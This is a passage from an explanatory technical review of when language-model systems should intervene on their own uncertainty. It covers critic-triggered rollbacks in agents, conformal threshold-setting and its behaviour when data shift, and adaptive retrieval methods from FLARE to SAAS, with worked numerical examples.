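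Both rates depend on the quality of the trigger and of the intervention. The trigger catches 60 percent of errors and the intervention repairs 40 percent of those, which gives the recovery rate of 24 percent. The trigger also flags 45 percent of right answers and the intervention breaks 10 percent of those, which gives the disruption rate of 4.5 percent. A trigger this weak is plausible, since belief entropy did about as badly in the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues. If a better trigger caught the same errors but flagged only 120 right answers, the same intervention would break 12 instead of 36, and the net gain would triple to 36 answers.

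The formula leaves out the money and time that interventions take. In the first case, the system intervenes 480 times to gain 12 right answers, or 40 times for each. At one cent per intervention, each extra right answer costs 40 cents, which may be worth paying for a legal search but not for a trivia game. If each intervention takes a minute of someone's time, each extra right answer takes 40 minutes.

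### The Intervention Paradox

Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested this accounting on agents. They trained a critic, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict from an agent's steps whether the task would end in failure. Its AUROC on held-out data was 0.94, much better than most signals in the previous section. However, the 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, and each was labeled with its task's final outcome, so there were far fewer than 1,372 independent cases. A critic with 14 billion parameters did no better.

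When the critic put the chance of failure above 60 percent, the system intervened in one of two ways. A rollback undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. A warning left the action in place and added a message asking the agent to reconsider. Each task allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions. The researchers tried both interventions with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated ones.

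They tested three agents on three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require facts from more than one source, GAIA has assistant tasks that require web searches and other tools, and ALFWorld has the simulated household tasks described above. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded, averaged over two or three runs.

| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Rollback, raw | Rollback, calibrated | Warning, raw | Warning, calibrated |
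|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
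| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

No intervention improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. With raw scores, rollback left GLM's result on HotPotQA unchanged, but MiniMax lost 26 points with the same critic and rollback. The paper's abstract gives 26 points as the largest drop, but MiniMax lost between 30 and 34.5 points on GAIA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where it failed 94 percent of the tasks without intervention.

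The samples were small, with 100 questions from HotPotQA, 30 tasks from GAIA and 202 from ALFWorld. The researchers calculated that the smallest effects they could reliably detect were about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. MiniMax's losses far exceed these thresholds, but the other two agents' losses on GAIA and the gain on ALFWorld do not. The ALFWorld gain was also the best of four variants, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it only as evidence of the effect's direction.

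Almost all the damage happened early. In every disrupted case examined, the agent would have had the right answer within its first two steps, but the critic interrupted it there. When left alone, Qwen immediately answered "Gweilo" to a question about which Cantonese slang term can mean both "ghost man" and a Westerner. After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English term, which counted as wrong. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen started with the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted. Qwen then ran a search, the critic interrupted that too, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer to 3 percent of the HotPotQA questions on its own and to 46 percent with interventions.

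Some interventions worked as intended. Qwen first guessed that Nick Carter had released more solo albums than Brady Seals, but after three interruptions it looked up the answer and corrected itself. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, however, the interventions recovered 7 of Qwen's 42 failures and disrupted 11 of its 58 successes. That makes r about 17 percent and d about 19 percent, so intervening would have helped overall only if the failure rate had been above 53 percent.

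The formula always fits such results because it only rearranges the counts. It makes a prediction only when someone measures r and d on one set of tasks and applies them to another. The paper's appendix has pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA that don't match the losses in the table. They include 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, which would be a clear gain. The success rates are therefore better evidence than the estimates of r and d for each agent.

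#### What a perfect critic could do

A perfect critic would prevent the collapse of MiniMax but leave most failures in place, because the agents rarely succeeded when given a second chance. The researchers estimated the effect on HotPotQA of rolling back only the runs that would otherwise fail. This sets d to zero, so the gain is p·r, which comes to 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax.

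The real critic did only slightly better than chance at choosing when to interrupt. On HotPotQA, Qwen got 51 percent right when the critic chose the moments and 49 percent when the system interrupted equally often at random. A rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step reached 53 percent without a critic's judgement. But on ALFWorld, a similar rule that allowed only late rollbacks took away the benefit, and Qwen's success fell from 5.8 to 4.3 percent.

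More informative warnings didn't reliably help either. When the agent's own model explained what might be wrong, Qwen scored 54 percent, up from 49.7 with the standard warning but still below its score with no warning. MiniMax fell further, from 36.7 to 24.7 percent.

#### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend testing an intervention on 50 to 100 pilot tasks, run with and without it, before deploying it. The developer estimates p, r and d from the results and deploys the intervention only if p exceeds d/(r + d) by a safety margin.

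The paper's pilot ran Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The recovery rate was about 12 percent and the disruption rate about 56 percent, which put the break-even failure rate at 82 percent. The agent failed about 89 percent of the tasks, so the pilot predicted a gain. Rollback raised success by 4.7 points in the pilot. It also helped on all 202 tasks, but less, raising success by 2.1 points with raw scores and 1.1 points with calibrated scores.

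A pilot of this size gives only a rough estimate of the disruption rate, d, when the agent seldom succeeds. With a success rate of 11 percent, 50 tasks contain five or six successes per run, and d would shift by a third or more if two of them had the opposite outcome. A 50-task pilot would probably reveal a loss as large as MiniMax's 26 points, but it would not reveal a gain of 2 points. The researchers haven't tested whether a pilot on one kind of task helps predict results on another, and they doubt that it does.

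### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set a threshold on held-out data, meaning cases they didn't use to build the signal. If they know which answers are right, they can count the errors each threshold would catch and the right answers it would interrupt. To find the threshold with the largest net gain, they also have to run the intervention on these cases and see which answers it repairs or breaks. Sometimes the best choice is never to intervene. When Vasudev and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 for Qwen on HotPotQA, success ranged from 43 to 54 percent, compared with 57 percent without the critic.

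A simpler method fixes the share of cases that the system flags. If a reviewer can check 50 out of every 1,000 answers, the developer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of recent signal values, so that the most uncertain 5 percent go to the reviewer. This requires no labels and keeps the workload predictable. But it controls only the number of interventions, so if a new model makes half as many errors, the system still flags 5 percent of its answers, and more of those interruptions are needless.

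Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it from conformal prediction, a set of methods that goes back to the late 1990s. The developer chooses a loss and an upper limit α for its average. For a trigger, the loss could be 1 when a wrong answer gets past without a flag and 0 in all other cases. The developer then takes n labelled cases and computes the average loss R(λ) at each setting λ, where a higher λ means that the system flags more. The method picks the lowest λ for which

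(n/(n + 1))·R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here B is the largest possible loss, which is 1, and the second term allows for the next case having that loss. Suppose a developer has 999 labelled answers and wants at most 5 percent of all answers to be both wrong and unflagged. If k wrong answers go unflagged at some setting, the left side is (k + 1)/1,000, so the developer can accept up to 49 of them. The chance that the next answer is wrong and unflagged is then at most 5 percent, averaged over the random draw of the labelled answers and the new one.

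This guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which means it could just as well have appeared anywhere among them. The limit holds even if the signal is poor or badly calibrated, but with a poor signal the system has to flag many right answers to stay within it.

The loss must also never rise as the system flags more answers. The number of unflagged errors meets this condition, but the final error rate doesn't, because more flags lead to more right answers being broken as well as more errors being repaired. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that adding or removing one case hardly changes its choice. A developer can therefore use the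 original method to limit unflagged errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the interventions do more good than harm.

### When the task or the model changes

The guarantee weakens quickly once new cases differ from old ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an upper bound for this situation, which adds up the statistical distance, from 0 to 1, between each labelled case's distribution and that of the new case. With 1,000 labelled cases, a distance of 0.001 for each adds 1 to the bound. That is the maximum loss, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. This is a worst case, and real systems may do much better.

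In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) let three small models decline school science questions when they were unsure. They chose thresholds using a variant of the method that should keep the error rate on answered questions below 10 percent in at least 95 percent of trials. Even when the new questions resembled those used to choose the thresholds, the error rate exceeded the limit in 9 to 11 percent of trials, which Salem and colleagues attributed to having only about 586 labelled questions.

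The researchers then set the threshold on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions but tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. The error rate now exceeded the limit in 47 percent of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 15 percent for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen's average error rate was 9.9 percent, still just within the limit, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed these failures.

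Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced the figure to zero for Qwen and Llama and to 11 percent for Gemma. But guarantees for each group make a system answer fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues combined separate thresholds with a correction that made the guarantee hold for all groups at once, Qwen answered 48 percent of the questions, compared with 85 percent under a single threshold.

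Changing the prompt alone can make a threshold unreliable. Salem's team set a threshold for Qwen using an ordinary prompt, and the error rate was 7.3 percent. When they kept the threshold but switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate rose to 20.3 percent, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7 percent, but the model then answered only 36 percent of the questions instead of 67 percent. With a prompt in formal academic language, the error rate was 7.8 percent. Developers would have struggled to predict which of the two prompts would push the error rate over the limit.

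A threshold set on one dataset can also be too strict for another. Salem and colleagues took thresholds from a harder set of exam questions and applied them to the science questions. Llama answered 29 percent of the science questions, although it could have answered about 70 percent with a threshold set on those questions. Qwen and Gemma answered none. A system that intervenes instead of declining would interrupt every answer from Qwen and Gemma at these thresholds.

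Setting a new threshold requires a fair number of labelled cases. To be 95 percent sure that the error rate is below 10 percent, a developer needs at least 29 answers with no errors, because a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time would get 29 in a row right with a probability of 0.9 to the power of 29, or just under 0.05. With 25 labelled questions, no threshold could meet this standard, so Llama could answer nothing. It answered 28 percent of the questions when the threshold was set on 50 labelled questions, 56 percent with 100, and 70 percent with 500.

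Thresholds can still work when the data change. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one benchmark of long factual answers and applied them to another. Error rates stayed close to the targets, though the trade-off was worse than on the original data. The two benchmarks test a similar skill, which probably helped. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) adds that, besides changed data, a signal's sensitivity to the exact threshold can cause a missed target, and some signals are more sensitive than others.

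The scale of the signal may change when the model changes. In *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026), the best threshold on an entropy-based score was 32 for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 39 for a model with 32 billion, and between 10 and 30 for models that write at greater length. The paper warns that these values may not carry over to other models, and proposes setting a new one from a small sample of questions. A company that replaces the model behind its product should therefore expect to set its thresholds again, even if the new model is better.

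### Why better calibration did not always help

Most recalibration methods keep the cases in the same order by score, so with a new threshold the system can flag exactly the same cases as before. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that recalibration cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the average shortfall from the best decision stayed at 0.318. Another method, which loses part of the order by giving some cases identical scores, worsened decisions based on a failure score.

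Recalibrating a critic's scores while keeping the same threshold has the same effect as changing the threshold on the raw scores. Vasudev and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the critic's log-odds by a constant fitted for each agent. For GLM the constant was 8.81, so a calibrated score of 0.6 corresponded to a raw score of about 0.97, and the system intervened 0.73 times per task instead of 2.50. For Qwen the constant was 2.27, and interventions fell from 2.36 to 1.74 per task. For MiniMax, the agent that most needed fewer interventions, the constant was 1.05, so almost nothing changed.

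Intervening less often should help where interventions do harm, but the results were mixed. Calibration improved GLM's performance on GAIA and slightly lowered it on HotPotQA, but all these differences are small enough to be noise. On ALFWorld, where intervening had been slightly useful, the success rate was lower with calibrated scores in five of six comparisons.

Calibration can also carry over badly to new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two versions of a method that calibrates confidence by checking whether a model's answers agree. When transferred between sets of mathematics problems, the version that relied on token probabilities did worse than the raw token probabilities. The version that learned its own first estimate of confidence transferred better.

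Good calibration is still useful when a system compares a probability directly with a penalty, as in Chow's rule. But a developer can't use it to predict how an agent will react to being interrupted. With raw scores, the critic interrupted GLM 2.50 times per task and MiniMax 2.78 times, yet rollback on HotPotQA lowered MiniMax's score by 26 points and didn't lower GLM's.

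## How does a system decide to look something up while it is answering?

In the simplest form of retrieval, the system searches with the user's question and puts the results into the prompt before the model writes anything. This works for many questions about a single fact, but less well for "Why did the founder of Versus die?", a question from the 2WikiMultihopQA test set. A good search for the cause of death needs the founder's name, which may appear only after the model has started to answer. A system that searches partway through an answer has to decide when to search and how to turn the unfinished text into a query.

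The basic methods for making this decision come from 2023 and 2024. The models they ran on, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are long out of date, but newer systems still use many of the same parts.

### FLARE: draft a sentence, then check it

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a method that works one sentence at a time. The model drafts the next sentence without search results. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least a threshold θ, the system keeps the sentence. If any token falls below θ, the system turns the draft into a query, searches, adds the documents to the prompt, and has the model write the sentence again. The system never searches when θ is 0 and searches for every sentence when θ is 1.

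Suppose a user asks about an invented bridge, and the model drafts "The Tarrow Bridge opened in 1931 and crosses the Lenn." If each word is one token, the probabilities might be:

| The | Tarrow | Bridge | opened | in | 1931 | and | crosses | the | Lenn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

With θ at 0.4, only "1931" falls below the threshold, which is enough to trigger a search. A system that used the average probability, 0.80, might well have kept the sentence without searching.

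FLARE can form the query in two ways. It can delete the doubtful tokens, which leaves "The Tarrow Bridge opened in and crosses the Lenn". Or it can have another model write a question that the doubtful tokens would answer, such as "In what year did the Tarrow Bridge open?" If the search finds a page that gives the year as 1934, the model rewrites the sentence with the new date, then drafts the next sentence. The system drops the documents from earlier searches so the prompt doesn't get too long.

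Deleting the doubtful words matters because a search for a wrong detail can return pages about the wrong thing. Jiang's team give the example of a draft that says Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. In their tests on 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-3.5 got 48.8 percent of answers exactly right when the query was the whole draft sentence, and 51.0 percent when the doubtful words were removed. Drafting ahead made a bigger difference, since only 39.0 percent were right when the system searched with the previous sentence instead. Generated questions and sentences with deletions worked about equally well as queries.

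FLARE can't distinguish uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about wording. In the example, "crosses" has a probability of only 0.58 because the model could just as well have written "spans". With θ at 0.6, that word alone would trigger a search. FLARE also needs token probabilities, and the model has to rewrite each sentence that triggers a search.

### Three variations from 2023 and 2024

In *Self-RAG*, published later in 2023, Asai, Wu and colleagues trained a model to signal when it should search. They had GPT-4 judge, for thousands of examples, whether outside documents would improve the response. They trained a smaller model to imitate those judgements, then used it to insert retrieval tokens into the final model's training text. The final model learned to predict these tokens like any others. Before each sentence, the system searches if the probability that the retrieval token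 is "yes" exceeds a threshold. A developer can set a low threshold for factual work and a high one for a personal essay.

After a search, the Self-RAG model writes a continuation for each document. It uses other special tokens to grade whether the document is relevant, whether it supports the text, and whether the text is useful, and the system keeps the best continuation. All of this requires training the model, which developers can't do with most commercial models. GPT-4 also produced the training labels by judging whether a request calls for documents, so the labels don't directly measure which facts the smaller model lacks.

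Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tackled the problem of harmless doubt about wording. They used attention, a set of weights inside the network that control how much each earlier token contributes to the computation of a later one. DRAGIN gives each token the score

entropy × highest attention weight from any later token × s

where s is 0 for common words such as "the" and "and", and 1 for all others. Suppose "1931" has an entropy of 3 bits and a highest attention weight of 0.4, while "crosses" has 1.5 bits and 0.1. Their scores are 1.2 and 0.15, so a threshold of 1 catches the date and ignores the verb.

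DRAGIN also builds its query from attention weights. It takes the earlier words that contributed most to the doubtful token and puts them in their original order. This helps when a sentence doesn't name its subject. If the draft were "It opened in 1931", FLARE would search for "It opened in", but DRAGIN could pick up "Tarrow Bridge" from an earlier sentence. DRAGIN then cuts the text off at the doubtful token, and the model continues from there with the search results in its prompt. The method works only if the system can read the model's attention weights. The score also depends on later tokens, so the model has to write past a token before the system can judge it.

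In *SeaKR* (2024), Yao, Qi and colleagues used the model's hidden states instead. Before each reasoning step, SeaKR samples 20 versions of the step and takes the hidden state at the end of each. It then computes a single number, the determinant of a matrix of their similarities, which is low when the states are alike and higher when they differ. This resembles semantic entropy, except that the system compares internal states and doesn't need to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. If the number is above a threshold, the system runs a search, forming the query by FLARE's method of deleting doubtful words.

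SeaKR uses the same number to choose among search results. It tries three passages in the prompt, one at a time, and keeps the one that leaves the model least uncertain. Yao's team reports that SeaKR's ways of using the results improved answers more than its choice of when to search. But a passage can make a model more consistent without making it right, as happened in the database tests by Ziletti and D'Ambrosi. SeaKR also takes a lot of computation, since each check requires 20 samples and comparing three passages requires three more checks.

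### When the doubt comes too late

A model may assign high probability to a wrong fact and become uncertain only afterwards. Suppose it writes "The director was Anna Reuss, who came from", which names the wrong director, and first becomes uncertain at the name of the town. A search may find Reuss's home town, but the answer will still be about the wrong person. DRAGIN goes back only as far as the uncertain token, so the wrong name stays. FLARE would rewrite the whole sentence, but its query would still contain the wrong name.

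Li, Tian and colleagues (2025; AAAI 2026), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, had three experts check 100 examples from 2WikiMultihopQA. In 33 percent of them, the model had already written something wrong before DRAGIN searched. The paper proposes a trigger, the Entropy-Trend Constraint (ETC), that responds to changes in entropy instead of waiting for a high value.

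If Hᵢ is the entropy at token i, leaving out common words, the first difference is the change from one token to the next:

ΔHᵢ = Hᵢ₊₁ − Hᵢ

The second difference is the change in that change, much as acceleration is the change in speed:

Δ²Hᵢ = ΔHᵢ₊₁ − ΔHᵢ = Hᵢ₊₂ − 2Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ

In this invented sequence, each value stands in the row of the token at which the system can first compute it.

| Token | Entropy (bits) | First difference | Second difference | Smoothed second difference |
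|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | | | |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | | |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

A trigger with a threshold of 2 bits of entropy fires at token 6. ETC with a threshold of 0.15 fires at token 5, when the entropy is only 0.9 bits.

The smoothing reduces the effect of a single odd token. The system averages the latest second difference with the previous one, giving less weight to whichever is further from the mean of all second differences so far. At token 5, the second differences so far are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and their mean is 0.2. The latest is 0.3 from the mean and the previous one is 0.1 from it, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The smoothed value is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2.

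With ETC, the share of late searches fell from 33 to 22 percent, and searches came 8.64 tokens earlier on average than with DRAGIN. ETC's use of second differences may not be very important. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, ETC averaged 0.344 over four question sets, compared with 0.341 for a version that used only first differences and 0.307 for DRAGIN.

ETC's formula also ignores the sign of the second difference, so a sudden fall in entropy can trigger a search when the model has become more certain. If entropy rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, every second difference is zero and ETC never triggers a search. ETC builds queries the way DRAGIN does, so it also needs access to attention weights.

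### Decide Then Retrieve: checking a whole draft answer

When answers are short, the system can let the model finish one and then decide whether to search. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, start from a simple rule. Searching pays off only if

P(search finds the right passage) × P(model uses it correctly) > P(model is right without it)

If the two chances on the left are 0.7 and 0.8, their product is 0.56, so a model with a 0.6 chance of being right without searching should answer directly. The rule is too pessimistic about searching because it assumes that a model never gives a right answer after a bad search.

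The system estimates only the right-hand side. The model writes an answer of T tokens without searching, and the system computes the length-normalised negative log-likelihood:

u = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)/T

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Dividing by T corrects for the answer's length. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, u is (0.105 + 0.511)/2, or about 0.31. The system searches if u is above a threshold.

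Chen's team tested thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01. These are strict, since staying below even 0.01 requires the tokens to have a typical probability (geometric mean) of at least 99 percent. The system therefore still searched for 84 to 92 percent of questions with Qwen2.5-7B, and for 71 to 84 percent with the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Asking the model whether to search worked far worse. Qwen2.5-7B requested a search for only 0.1 percent of questions, although it got just 23 percent exactly right without one.

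Once the trigger fires, the system runs two searches, one with the user's question and one with a short passage that the model writes about the question. The passage may contain useful words that a brief question lacks. Earlier methods often joined the two into one query, so a detail the model invented could spoil the whole search. Searching separately preserves the results for the original question.

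The system then has to choose among the documents from both searches. It represents the question, the passage and each document as vectors, and measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If a document's similarity is s₁ to the question and s₂ to the passage, its score is the cosine of the two angles added together:

s₁s₂ − √(1 − s₁²) × √(1 − s₂²)

The researchers intend this to favour documents that match both. But when two documents have the same total similarity, the formula gives the less balanced one a higher score. A document with similarities of 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.28, while one with 0.95 and 0.65 scores 0.38.

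The method makes one decision per question, so it can't respond to a gap that appears halfway through a long answer. It also generates a draft answer every time and usually throws it away.

### ReaLM-Retrieve: checking each reasoning step

Reasoning models make it harder to time a search because they can write thousands of tokens before they answer. Searching after every sentence would be slow, and a single search at the start happens before it is clear what information the model will need later. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes ReaLM-Retrieve, a system that decides once per reasoning step whether to search.

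A step is a stretch of text that completes one inference before the model moves on to the next. Guo's team had people mark the boundaries between steps in 2,847 reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1, then trained a small classifier on those marks to find the boundaries. The classifier relies on words such as "therefore" and "however", changes of topic, and line breaks. The average step has 127 tokens, compared with 23 for a sentence.

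At the end of each step, the system computes

uncertainty = 0.40 × stated doubt + 0.35 × entity entropy + 0.25 × disagreement

The system measures stated doubt by asking the model to rate its confidence in the current conclusion from 0 to 100. The paper describes dividing this figure by 100, but a high score means doubt only if the result is also subtracted from 1. The system measures entity entropy by looking up each name in the step in the document collection and checking how the match scores are spread. Names with ambiguous or thin coverage score high, so this measure depends on the collection, not the model. The system measures disagreement by sampling three continuations at important steps and comparing them. None of these measures requires token probabilities or hidden states.

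The researchers chose the weights so that the score would track how much a search improves the answer (the intervention advantage from the previous section), not just the risk of error. The score's correlation with this improvement was 0.72.

In one example, the question asks for the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall came down. When the model recalled that the wall fell in 1989, its stated doubt was 0.31, and the system let it continue. After the model named *Driving Miss Daisy* as the winner, its stated doubt was 0.68 and the entity entropy was 0.81. The weighted sum of these two is 0.40 × 0.68 + 0.35 × 0.81, or about 0.56, and disagreement could add at most 0.25. The system searched at that point, and once more for the director.

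#### The learned policy

A small network, called the policy, combines the uncertainty score with the question, the current step and the record of earlier searches to produce a probability. The system searches if this probability is above 0.65. Guo's team trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and those that earn more reward become more likely. The reward was the quality of the final answer minus penalties for the number of searches and the delay. This training did not change the reasoning model.

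A second small network, trained along with the policy, forms the query. Queries for the missing information, such as how a person relates to an event, worked better than copies of the current step. The system pauses the model at the end of the step and adds the evidence with a short instruction to continue.

On MuSiQue, a set of questions requiring two to four linked facts, the system reached an F1 score of 71.2 percent with 1.8 searches per question. F1 here measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer. IRCoT, an older method that searches at fixed intervals, reached 65.4 percent with 3.4 searches. Both used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When Guo's team replaced the uncertainty score with random values, the system made the same number of searches but scored only 62.7 percent, which is the best evidence that timing matters. Replacing the learned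 policy with a fixed threshold gave 68.9 percent with 2.4 searches.

#### The time each search takes

Guo's team also report cutting the time per search to 0.66 seconds, from 2.1 seconds in a basic version that searches at every step. While the model is still reasoning, the system predicts the next query and fetches the results in advance, which avoids the wait in 37 percent of cases. It keeps only the relevant sentences from each document, which shortens the added text by 73 percent. For open-weight models, it also reuses stored computations for text that hasn't changed.

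The 0.66 seconds looks too low. An answer took 12.4 seconds without searching and 14.1 seconds with 1.8 searches, so searching added 1.7 seconds, or 0.94 seconds per search. The same calculation reproduces the paper's figures for all the other methods. Even so, 0.94 seconds would be less than half the time of the basic version.

To use ReaLM-Retrieve, a developer has to train several small networks, with nearly 20,000 examples for the policy alone, and be able to pause the model partway through its reasoning. When the researchers trained the policy on a different set of questions, the F1 score on MuSiQue fell by 2.3 points. The system takes about 14 seconds per answer, so it is better suited to a research assistant than to live search.

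#### A probe as the trigger

A system with access to a model's hidden states can check each reasoning step without asking the model anything. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden state tends to change more erratically from layer to layer during wrong steps. They trained a probe on the size and direction of these changes. On medical questions, its AUROC for detecting wrong steps was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the probe flags a step, the system searches with the step's most important words and has the model rewrite the whole step, which also removes any error near its beginning.

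This reduced searches by about 72 percent for Llama and by 32 to 52 percent for Qwen compared with searching at every step, and average accuracy was similar. But GPT-5.1 had prepared the collection of factual statements for each test, so a search was probably more likely to find something useful than one on the open web.

### Models that learn when to search

A model can also write its own search requests, with no separate trigger. Jiang's team tried this in 2023 by giving GPT-3.5 instructions and examples. This approach got 42.4 percent of the 2WikiMultihopQA answers exactly right, compared with 51.0 percent when FLARE used a probability threshold to trigger searches. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to search.

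The Search-R1 prompt instructs the model to reason first and allows it to search any number of times if it lacks some knowledge. To search, the model writes a query between two special markers. When the software detects the closing marker, it runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues. The process ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

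In training, the model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely, including the choice to search and the wording of the query. Training excludes tokens from retrieved documents, because the model didn't write them. Jin's team report average relative improvements of 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 percent for Qwen2.5-3B over other retrieval methods.

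This approach needs no uncertainty signal and no separate rule for building queries, but the developer has to train the main model and has no threshold for adjusting how often it searches. ReaLM-Retrieve has a threshold that the developer can change at any time, and it can use a model that only its owner can train.

Rewarding only the final answer also gives the model no reason to search sparingly. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with such a reward and tracked its searches. By training step 50 it almost never answered without searching, and later about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. With a fixed penalty for every search, the model stopped making searches it needed, and its training collapsed at around step 250. A fixed rule also can't adjust as the model becomes able to answer more questions without searching. The share of such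 questions rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300.

SAAS therefore has the model attempt each training question with and without search, and uses the results to set the penalty for searching. If enough attempts succeed without search, it penalizes every search. If attempts succeed only with search, it penalizes only the searches beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. If the comparison is unclear, it penalizes none. Suppose each penalty is 0.1 and the model reaches the right answer after three searches. It gets a reward of 0.7 if the question needed no search, and 0.9 if it needed two.

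The penalties apply only to fully correct answers, so the model can't improve the reward for a wrong answer by searching less. They start only once accuracy has stopped improving, which gives the model time to learn how to search. In tests on seven question sets with Qwen2.5-7B, SAAS averaged 48.7 percent accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 42.9 percent and 1.25 searches for Search-R1. HiPRAG, which rewards individual searches for being informative, was slightly more accurate at 49.8 percent but averaged 2.19 searches. SAAS needs extra computation in training because the model must attempt every question under both conditions.

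A model can't answer some questions no matter how often it searches. *BAPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach search agents to say "I don't know" in such cases. If training always rewarded "I don't know" more than a wrong answer, an agent might learn to give up too early. BAPO therefore compares a group of attempts at the same question and rewards "I don't know" only when the agent appears unable to answer, even with search.

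## Does searching only when unsure beat always or never searching?

A system that searches only when the model is unsure has to beat two simpler systems, one that always searches and one that never does. It should also beat a system that runs the same number of searches on randomly chosen questions, because otherwise the uncertainty signal adds nothing. Selective search wins some of these comparisons, but usually by a small margin. The result depends heavily on how good the search is and how many facts a question requires.

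### Simple triggers on a small, older model

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search. Eight were published systems, including FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR, and 27 were general uncertainty signals used as simple triggers. With a simple trigger, the model first answers without searching. If the signal is too high, the system searches once and the model answers again. All the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a keyword search of Wikipedia, and 500 questions from each of six datasets.

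On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Llama got 44.6 percent right without searching and 49.6 percent when the system always searched. A simple method that decided when to search by measuring how similar the wording of several sampled answers was got 51.2 percent right, with an average of 0.58 searches per question. Rowen Hybrid, a more elaborate method that compares answers across two languages and across models, got 49.4 percent right and needed 55 model calls and about seven searches per question.

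The lead over always searching is only 8 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The similarity trigger also needs more model calls than the 1.6 reported in the paper. That figure equals one first answer plus 0.58 second answers, so it seems to leave out the extra samples. A trigger based on the highest token entropy in the answer needed no extra samples and did nearly as well, scoring 50.6 percent with 0.73 searches.

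Results were very different on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several facts. Five of the best simple triggers got between 37.6 and 38.4 percent right, about the same as always searching once (37.4 percent). They were hardly selective, searching for at least 93 percent of the questions. DRAGIN, with 2.9 searches per question, got 45.6 percent right, which was 36 more questions than the best simple trigger.

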